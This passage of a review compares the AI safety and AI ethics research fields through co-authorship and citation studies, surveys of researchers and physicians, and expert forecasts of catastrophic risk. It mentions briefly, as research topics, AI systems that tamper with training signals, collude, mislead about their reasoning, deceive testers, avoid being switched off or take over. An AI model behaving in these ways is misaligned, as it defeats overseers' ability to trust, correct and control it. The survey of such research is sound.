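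The distance between researchers is better evidence of a gap. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers are therefore slightly less likely to be within five steps of each other than of safety researchers, perhaps because AI ethics is itself a loose collection of small groups.

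### Who discusses whom

People can argue in print for years without writing a paper together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat the other field. They used 3,555 papers. The ethics papers come from the proceedings of FAccT and AIES. The safety papers come from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), from 35 laboratories and other organisations, and from individual researchers.

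A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. These two scores sort the papers into four modes of engagement.

| Mode | What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignores the other field or mentions it only in passing | 3,392 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Uses ideas from both fields but avoids their disagreements | 72 |
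| Critical bridging | Addresses the disagreements and looks for common ground | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Mainly tries to discredit the other side | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scores behind the 95.4% figure cannot distinguish refusing to discuss the other field from having no reason to mention it. The model was told to give the lowest engagement score to any paper that never addresses the other field as a field, even if the paper and that field share a topic. An ethics paper about alignment that never mentions safety research would therefore get that score, and it would count as disengaged unless it scored well for bringing the two fields' concerns together.

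The labels for the 163 remaining papers are also somewhat uncertain. A person checked the model's scores on 272 papers, and agreement was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With groups this small, a few dozen wrong labels could change the results.

Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. One, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote without naming, calls worries about losing control of AI "an extremely premature set of concerns". Another warns policymakers about "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise". Safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers. They aren't necessarily more generous, since their concerns already dominate the headlines and they have less need to attack anyone.

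Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think much of the dispute is about how capable AI can become, and less of it is about moral values. Häggström reached a similar conclusion about the distraction argument. If they are right, evidence about AI's abilities could resolve part of the dispute.

The confrontational papers also cover the other field's subjects about as much as the bridging papers do. Among ethics papers, the other field's topics make up 30% of the categories in confrontational work, 39% in bridging work and 17% in disengaged work.

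### Problems that both fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks they address, based on titles and abstracts. Both fields study models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, malicious use, and how systems behave on data unlike their training data.

Ethics and safety researchers often want different things from the same research. Ethics researchers who study explanations may want to help someone who was refused a loan understand and challenge the decision. Safety researchers are more likely to examine a model's internal workings so they can monitor or control it. An explanation that satisfies the loan applicant could be useless for detecting a model that deceives its testers, and vice versa.

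Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study algorithmic management at work, data collected without consent, the unequal effects of climate damage and the lack of ways to appeal automated decisions. Safety researchers study AI systems that improve themselves, tamper with their training signals, collude with one another or give misleading accounts of their own reasoning.

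Neither field's paper counts match its reputation very well. In ethics, bias in automated decisions is by far the most common category, with 843 papers, while job losses and wage polarization have 15 and the energy consumption of AI has 14. Critics of the safety community often say the last two categories are neglected harms, but their own main conferences have published little on them either. In safety, 282 papers cover poor modelling choices, 37 cover self-improving AI, and 21 cover the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

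This supports the conclusion of *AI Safety for Everyone* that safety research covers much more than existential risk. But that review covered mainly peer-reviewed work, and the larger collection leaves out blog posts, where safety researchers do much of their arguing about catastrophe. Counting those posts would probably make the field look more focused on existential risk.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of titles and abstracts year by year and found that the two literatures are also becoming more alike, mostly because safety papers increasingly resemble ethics papers. They suggest that the similarity may instead be growing because researchers in both fields now write with the same AI tools.

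### Where the boundary falls

Measuring a gap between two fields requires deciding where each one ends. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University uses a wider definition of AI safety that includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Its report *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. By this definition, much of the separation that Roytburg and Miller measured would be within AI safety.

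Other divisions appear when the field is defined more narrowly. Anna Thieser and colleagues, social science doctoral students, built a co-authorship network from 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025. They chose the papers by hand, starting with landmark works and checking them against expert reading lists. Over 95% of the 1,815 authors are linked through chains of co-authorship, but academics and company researchers form separate clusters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, yet universities were more central to the network. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of those best placed to connect other researchers.

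The results are preliminary, and other researchers objected that 200 papers was far too few and that the selection missed much of the work done through fellowship programmes. Thieser replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and asked for suggestions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which is based on fieldwork, describes AI safety as one coherent "epistemic community". The network complicates that account, although people can share values and methods while working for institutions that seldom collaborate.

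Both large studies have gaps that probably exaggerate or distort the divide. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, where much safety research appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from two conferences and most of their safety papers from a list of organisations, so some of the contrast may reflect differences between conferences and laboratories. Neither study covers the law reviews, books and social science journals where many critics of AI publish.

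The two studies cover almost no medical research, and neither searched *The Lancet*, *JAMA* or any other clinical journal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded safety papers about specific applications, and Roytburg and Miller told their language model to reject papers that merely apply AI to another field. A trial of a diagnostic tool would not have qualified for either study, even if it revealed a lot about harm to patients. The studies also include almost no policy journals. Their evidence therefore concerns a divide among people who mostly publish alongside computer scientists, and shows very little about how those people relate to physicians or governments.

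### Hostility or specialization?

Specialists mostly write with one another, and separation between fields need not reflect conflict. Cardiology papers, for example, rarely discuss dermatology. Showing that safety and ethics are unusually far apart would require the same measurements for two neighbouring fields that get on well, such as computer vision and speech recognition. Neither large study compared safety and ethics with such a pair. If the pair's homophily were also around 83%, the finding for safety and ethics would be unremarkable.

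The records fit ordinary specialization better than open hostility. Fewer than 1% of the papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample are confrontational. Even in the 163 papers that engage with the other field or combine its ideas with their own, only 1.4% of positions on a risk or safeguard are outright rejections. But journals and conferences discourage insults, and people who dislike each other may simply stop collaborating, which would look the same as specialization in these records. Social media and blogs would be better places to look for hostility, but neither study covers them.

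The timing of the split could help distinguish between the explanations. Roytburg and Miller's data begin in 2020, three years before the public quarrel over the pause letter and the extinction statement. If cross-field collaboration fell after 2023 while the topics stayed much the same, hostility would be a more plausible cause. Roytburg and Miller report a single homophily figure for the whole period, so this has not yet been tested.

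Specialization can cause harm even without hostility between groups, because one group's safeguard may undermine another's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger and colleagues, who noted that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalized groups. They also cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that it is harder to make a model both robust and private than to achieve either goal alone. A team that works on only one of these goals can report success without noticing the damage to the other.

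Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two fields to study such conflicts together, and they propose four other shared projects:

- working out what tests of AI systems can and cannot establish
- setting rules for openly released models that address both misuse and concentrated power
- studying the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, a subject that only six of the 163 papers address
- giving public bodies the knowledge and authority to oversee companies that are racing one another

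The first looks the most promising, because about three quarters of the 163 papers already deal with the evidence behind safety claims, and the share is similar in each field. It also doesn't require agreement about extinction. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped and someone who fears it will escape human control both have reason to want tests that measure what they are supposed to measure.

Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that require a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. They also want conference tracks, workshops and meetings for doctoral students that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. This requirement would reduce homophily, but neither study offers evidence that writing together changes which risks people think matter. Roytburg and Miller presented their proposals at IASEAI, a conference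 founded to unite safety and ethics. They note that its call for papers still tends to put the two in separate tracks.

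## What surveys of researchers and physicians show

Surveys can reveal worries that don't appear in researchers' publications. In one large survey of AI researchers, only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. In another, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5%. These results can both be true because the two teams asked different questions.

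### What worries AI researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) examined whether the most vocal people in the debate represented AI researchers in general. They emailed 99,516 randomly chosen people who had posted AI papers to a preprint server between 2020 and early 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Just over three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and a quarter worked in the United States.

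One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk, fewer than mentioned hype about AI (5.1%) or bias (4.5%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology whose dangers come from how people use it.

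The 3.4% for existential risk depends on how the team drew its categories. Separate categories cover "alignment and control" (4.0% of answers), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these make up as much as 12% of answers, although some answers may be in more than one category. The team also split up worries about how people use AI, and nearly 25% of answers mention malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Worries about use are therefore about seven times as common as worries about existential risk, but only about twice as common as the broader group of worries about advanced AI.

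The categories also give little indication of the size of the harm. Malicious use could cover both the fear that terrorists will use AI to start a pandemic and the fear of blackmail. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes that few of the people who worried about misuse described a specific case. It is therefore impossible to tell how many of them had a catastrophe in mind.

### How likely AI researchers think extinction is

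In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley with an interest in existential risk, surveyed people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It contacted about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part. In one question, it asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but some respondents gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

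AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups different versions of this question. Adding a 100-year limit left the median at 5%. Another version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The higher median is illogical, because a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than a disaster with any cause. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

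These numbers are three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in June 2026 it still described the results as "coming soon".

### How both results can be true

Suppose that 100 researchers each believe there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, but 40 name misinformation as their greatest worry, 35 name job losses and 25 name criminals. Their median answer to AI Impacts' question would be 5%, and none of them would name extinction in answer to UCL's. The 5% is a probability and the 3% is a share of people, so the numbers don't contradict each other.

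UCL's open question records only each researcher's greatest worry, so someone who is very worried about extinction but slightly more worried about jobs counts only under jobs. An answer of 5% to AI Impacts' extinction question could come from someone who thinks about the subject every day or from someone who had never considered it before.

A 5% chance of losing all eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who believed that estimate and ranked risks by expected deaths would surely name extinction first. Perhaps researchers don't rank their worries that way, or don't take their own 5% literally. They may also have had something milder than extinction in mind, or have taken "worries you" to mean problems they can already see. The two surveys cannot show which explanation is right. A better survey would ask the same people both questions, and ask those whose answers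 seemed to conflict to explain why.

### The dispute over probability questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several AI researchers' objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

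Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the pause letter, pointed out that AI Impacts had left the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES out of its survey. Others distrusted the survey because AI Impacts has taken money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded campaigns about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues object, more basically, that asking for forecasts treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and that the resulting numbers hide how uncertain and divided the field is.

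Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers most of these points in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Of the people who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, which suggests that the questions didn't drive sceptics away. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they read anything about extinction. Grace also found the same median, 5%, among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, which is hard to explain if worried enthusiasts had produced the result.

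Grace accepts that these guesses are unreliable, but says governments bet on the future whenever they regulate a technology or leave it alone. So the guesses of informed people may be better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. They also disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

This is a good defence of the sample but a weaker defence of the numbers. In an experiment by other researchers that Grace discusses, one group saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that AI researchers would react the same way, because somebody who means one in a million would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

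Even so, a much smaller effect would matter to anyone who multiplies probabilities by deaths. In the earlier example of a government choosing between two risks, the ranking reversed when the chance of disaster fell below 1 in 80,000. The survey is decent evidence that many AI researchers do not dismiss the danger of extinction, but it is a poor source for the probability in such a calculation.

Grace also admits that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction. The question covers disempowerment as well, and some respondents wrote about outcomes in which people survive. Headlines that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore went beyond the survey's findings.

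### How the choice of respondents changes the number

Other groups have given much higher probabilities in answer to similar questions.

| Respondents | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no time limit | 5% |
| Leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
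| Audience at a Harvard event on AI | Almost the same question as the researchers | 40–60% |

The leaders were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on such risks. The organisers asked for their estimates in February 2026, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. People who think extinction from AI is very unlikely rarely make a career of preventing it, so a high median is unsurprising. The median reflects how worried this community is, and quoting it as the view of "AI experts" would be misleading.

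The leaders also differed in how they understood the question. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the 59 leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing AI itself from taking over. The question was about changes to current spending, so some may have thought that AI takeover already gets a larger share. Still, many critics of AI safety also worry about concentrated power, and they may have more in common with the leaders here than the two groups' probability estimates suggest.

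The Harvard audience was even more pessimistic than the leaders. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the audience's answers from before the event, so the speakers cannot have caused the gap. The most likely explanation is that people who worry about AI are keener to attend an evening event about AI and extinction. But the organisers had also changed the question's wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years since AI Impacts' survey.

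Experts may also disagree because some know the arguments less well than others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how they reacted to its arguments. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The experts who were least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas.

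Safety researchers might conclude that their colleagues would worry more if they read more of the arguments. But worried people could also be seeking out the arguments, or people could be picking up both the vocabulary and the worry from the same friends. In AI Impacts' much larger sample, respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else, which suggests that reading has only a modest effect.

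Researchers' worries also seem to depend on what they think AI will become. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who did not agree were much more likely to complain about hype (10% against 2%). This fits Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's view that much of the dispute between safety and ethics is about how capable AI can become. Yet researchers who thought general intelligence was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

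### What physicians worry about

Physicians may give different answers because the questions are about their patients and their work. For *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 experts, mostly clinicians and ethicists, about the risks of AI in medicine and developed 21 statements from the interviews. Between June and August 2024, they asked 600 physicians in 19 Chinese provinces how far they agreed with each statement.

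| Statement, in short | Physicians who agreed |
|---|---|
| Commercial use of patient data infringes patients' rights | 76.0% |
| When AI misdiagnoses, it is unclear who is accountable | 75.7% |
| AI's uncertainty raises doubts among patients and families | 72.3% |
| AI treatment errors endanger lives | 52.2% |
| AI diagnostic errors delay treatment | 51.3% |
| AI threatens physicians' job security | 41.0% |

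More physicians agreed that liability for medical AI is unclear than agreed that its errors endanger patients. They judged each statement separately and did not rank them, so the results do not show which problem they consider worse. Physicians can easily accept the statement about liability because China has no clear rules on who is responsible when medical AI fails. They need some idea of how often the tools fail to judge whether errors endanger lives, and 45% of these physicians had never used AI in their clinical work.

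All 21 statements describe a harm, and people tend to agree with survey statements, so the percentages are probably somewhat too high. They also measure only opinion, and medical researchers would want a trial before deciding whether a tool delays treatment.

None of the statements is about extinction, loss of control or the use of AI to make a biological weapon, so a physician who was very worried about an engineered pandemic had no way to report it. The survey therefore cannot show that physicians care less than computer scientists about catastrophe, but it does show which risks come up when medical experts discuss AI in their own field.

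As in Field's survey, people who knew more were often more worried. Physicians with specialised AI training agreed more strongly than those with none that misdiagnosis, privacy leaks and unclear liability were problems. They may have learned about these problems in training, or sought the training because they were already worried about them.

### Experts compared with the public

Experts and the public differ more over AI's benefits than over its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Respondents in both surveys chose possible harms from a list, and both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

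The groups were much further apart when they weighed risks against benefits. 9% of researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. Over a third of the public did not believe that AI could improve people's lives at all, a view that fewer than 1% of researchers shared. These differences are large, whereas small ones mean little because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered about a year after the public.

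American surveys show a similar pattern. Bao (2022) found in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* that AI scientists and the public saw similar levels of risk, but the scientists expected more benefit. In later work with colleagues, Bao classed 41% of AI scientists as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

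The Pew Research Center compared 1,013 AI experts with the American public in 2025. It found that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Both groups wanted more regulation, so the experts' optimism should not be read as opposition to it.

Question wording also affects the public's answers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll from the following month in which about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could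 call both goals very important, whereas UCL's question about "one thing" forced researchers to choose.

### Who replied, and when

Most of the researchers invited to these surveys did not respond. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders, and 15% of the people it contacted responded. UCL offered no payment and reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts every survey started. The 4,260 responses it analysed came from 4.3% of the people invited, and answers to the open question came from 3.7% of them.

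AI Impacts compares its 15% response rate with UCL's 4%, which is a little unfair because the 15% includes people who answered only part of the survey. About 14% of its invitees reached the last question, against 5.3% who completed UCL's survey, so AI Impacts still did better. It also checked whether people who replied differed from those who did not. It found, for example, that women were about a third less likely than average to take part.

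Low response rates cast more doubt on AI Impacts' median than on UCL's finding that few researchers worry most about existential risk. If researchers with that worry were only half as likely as others to answer UCL's survey, their true share would be about 6.6% instead of 3.4%, which is still a small minority. Half of AI Impacts' respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. If such people were twice as likely as others to reply, they would make up only a third of the field, and the true median would be below 5%. People who had hardly thought about the subject gave matching answers, which suggests that the bias was not that large but does not rule it out.

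Zhang and colleagues report a response rate of 96.93% for the physicians' survey, but this is the share of returned questionnaires that they kept, 600 out of 619. They sent the link through hospitals and WeChat groups and encouraged physicians to pass it on, so nobody knows what share of the people who saw it responded. Physicians from large hospitals were overrepresented, and they may feel less threatened by AI than those in small clinics.

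All three surveys also took place before the advances of 2025 and 2026, and there are signs that opinion has shifted since. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI's abilities will grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI progress deliberately. A petition does not record how many colleagues refused to sign, so it cannot show how common this view is. But it does show the views of some company employees, who were a minority in the UCL survey, and the signers include OpenAI's chief scientist.

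In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The question was about policy, so the result does not replace the 3% or the 5%. A researcher could want a slowdown because of the risk of extinction, job losses or the power that a few companies are gaining.

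## Expert forecasts and structured debates

The researchers and physicians in these surveys answered alone, so a respondent who had misread a question or never heard a good argument for the other side had no chance to find out. Forecasting researchers have tried to fix this by showing experts one another's reasons, or by having them argue for weeks, before they give a final forecast. They have learned a lot about what people disagree on but have hardly brought the two sides closer together.

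### How a Delphi study works

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds. After each round, the organisers show everyone how the panel answered and why, and the experts can revise their answers. Nobody knows who wrote which comment, so a famous professor's opinion carries no extra weight. Disagreements that come from a misunderstood definition should also disappear. Medical researchers often use Delphi studies to write clinical guidelines when they lack good trials.

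*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The panel rated the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository, which some of the same researchers had built. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems.

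For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm that AI might cause over the next five years. Someone who gave 60 points to "substantial", 30 to "severe" and 10 to "catastrophic" put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10%. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new safeguards against AI's risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the details open, so one expert may have pictured a licensing law and another a voluntary code.

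### What the panel expected by 2030

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | What it covers | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that can deceive people, hack, design weapons or copy itself | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
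| Competitive dynamics | Companies or states that race each other and release unsafe systems | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People who use AI to make or use weapons, including malware | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | AI that concentrates wealth and power in a few hands | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | AI that misleads its users by accident | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

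The order within this list means little, because average severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. The list also reflects the whole range of harm, not just the worst level. AI systems that pursue their own goals were not in the top five, although the panel gave them about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than its estimate for false information. Some categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

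The panel expected pragmatic mitigations to make every risk less severe, but still gave each one at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Environmental harm had the fewest raters, so its ranking alongside weapons is less certain than it looks.

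"Catastrophic" here covers more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, but also harms not measured in money, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. The 18% for power centralization may therefore reflect concern about democracy more than about deaths. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as equally bad values a life at $100,000, far less than rich countries will usually spend to save one. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. They acknowledge that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equally bad.

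It is tempting to combine the 18 estimates into one. If 18 independent disasters each had a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

But if a single disaster could count under every heading, the overall chance might be as low as 21.5%, the highest of the individual estimates. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding the estimates together, because the panel never estimated the combined chance and the disasters probably share causes.

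The panel's priorities were also scattered. Each expert could name up to three of the 24 risks as most concerning, including risks outside their own field. Only 26.8% chose the top-ranked risk, weapons and cyberattacks, followed by power centralization at 23.5% and disinformation and influence at 22.1%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity. Experts may worry about it for reasons that a severity scale based on deaths and dollars doesn't capture, or people outside the field may overrate it.

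The panel's makeup affects how high its ratings are. Members needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI's risks and governance, so they were mostly people who had chosen to work on the subject. Some had nominated themselves, and of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20% took part. Members rated the dangers they knew best, which are often the ones that had worried them enough to study. About 79% came from Europe or North America, and 68% were men. Most worked in universities or other research organisations, while nine worked for leading AI companies and 12 for governments.

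Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the data or the conclusions. The paper has 188 authors. Many were also panellists, and two work at the bank.

### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel also judged how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. Experts rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. An affected stakeholder might be a loan applicant who is rejected by means of an AI system she never uses herself. The experts rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable.

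The panel considered developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible for nearly every risk, and said much the same of governments, regulators and standards bodies. It gave affected stakeholders minimal or moderate responsibility. One panellist compared the situation to social media, where individuals spread false stories but the platforms are best placed to stop them. Another thought users should bear more of the responsibility, and argued that if knife makers were held responsible for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives.

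This gap is common in other industries. Airline passengers can't inspect the engines, so they depend on engineers and regulators who can. But aviation has compulsory standards, inspections and liability rules that make carelessness expensive. Saeri and colleagues argue that such rules are new or missing for AI, where a company that slows down to make its product safer bears the cost while everyone else shares the benefit. They see this as a reason not to rely on developers' voluntary efforts.

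Better data could settle many disputes about who is vulnerable, but not the dispute about who is responsible, because that depends on what people owe one another. The experts also judged the public's exposure on the public's behalf, which would not satisfy critics who want the people AI has harmed to help decide what to do about it.

In health care, the panel worried most about loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Chinese physicians had also ranked privacy high among their concerns, which suggests that the two groups see similar dangers in hospitals, though their lists of the worst risks have little in common.

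### How the threshold changes the forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track opinion as AI changes. LEAP surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The experts include economists as well as computer scientists, according to the project's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

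*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports wave 9 of a Forecasting Research Institute survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

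The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and it described different futures for this question. In 2030, AI is only a capable assistant if progress is slow, but it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks if progress is rapid.

| Study | What counts | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of another kind, from one type of AI risk | 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
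| LEAP, Wave 9 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event | 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP, Wave 9 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid progress |

LEAP's experts put the chance of a deadly or very expensive AI accident at 62%, and the chance that AI will kill 800 million people in the next few years at 0.08%. A journalist could accurately quote either number alone, but readers would get opposite impressions of what experts believe depending on which one was quoted.

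Superforecasters are known as sceptics about AI risk, but here they gave a higher probability than the experts. They may doubt that AI will end humanity but still expect it to cause serious accidents. The public gave a lower figure, even though British people were three times as likely as AI researchers to say that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. People can dislike what AI is doing to their jobs or customer service without expecting a disaster.

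The threshold doesn't explain every difference. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would happen at all, and a 25% chance that, if it did, it would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Part of the gap may come from the Delphi scale, which includes slow damage to democracy and other harms that don't have to come from a single event. The Delphi estimates are also averages, which a few very worried people can pull up, whereas LEAP reports medians. The rest may reflect who was on each panel.

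The financial thresholds are less dramatic than they sound, because losses that most people would call a crime wave could count as catastrophic. Losses from online crime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, the median LEAP expert expected $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If losses in the years between follow the same trend, the total for 2026 to 2030 would be about $170 billion. A Delphi panellist who attributed 60% of that total to AI would have to call the result catastrophic.

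The Forecasting Research Institute says that rapid progress makes a global catastrophe roughly five times as likely as slow progress does. The experts' forecasts for 2050 (5% against 1%) and 2100 (10% against 2%) match that ratio, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. Experts attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, compared with about 30% if it is slow. This again suggests that much of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become.

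Combining these forecasts into a single probability requires knowing how likely each future is. In an early LEAP report, the institute presented a figure as the probability of rapid progress by 2030, but panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress by that year. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that these are different quantities, and the institute corrected its wording.

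### What months of argument changed

Before LEAP, the institute had tested whether the two sides could persuade each other. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters discussed AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither side persuaded the other much. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, compared with about 2% for the median superforecaster.

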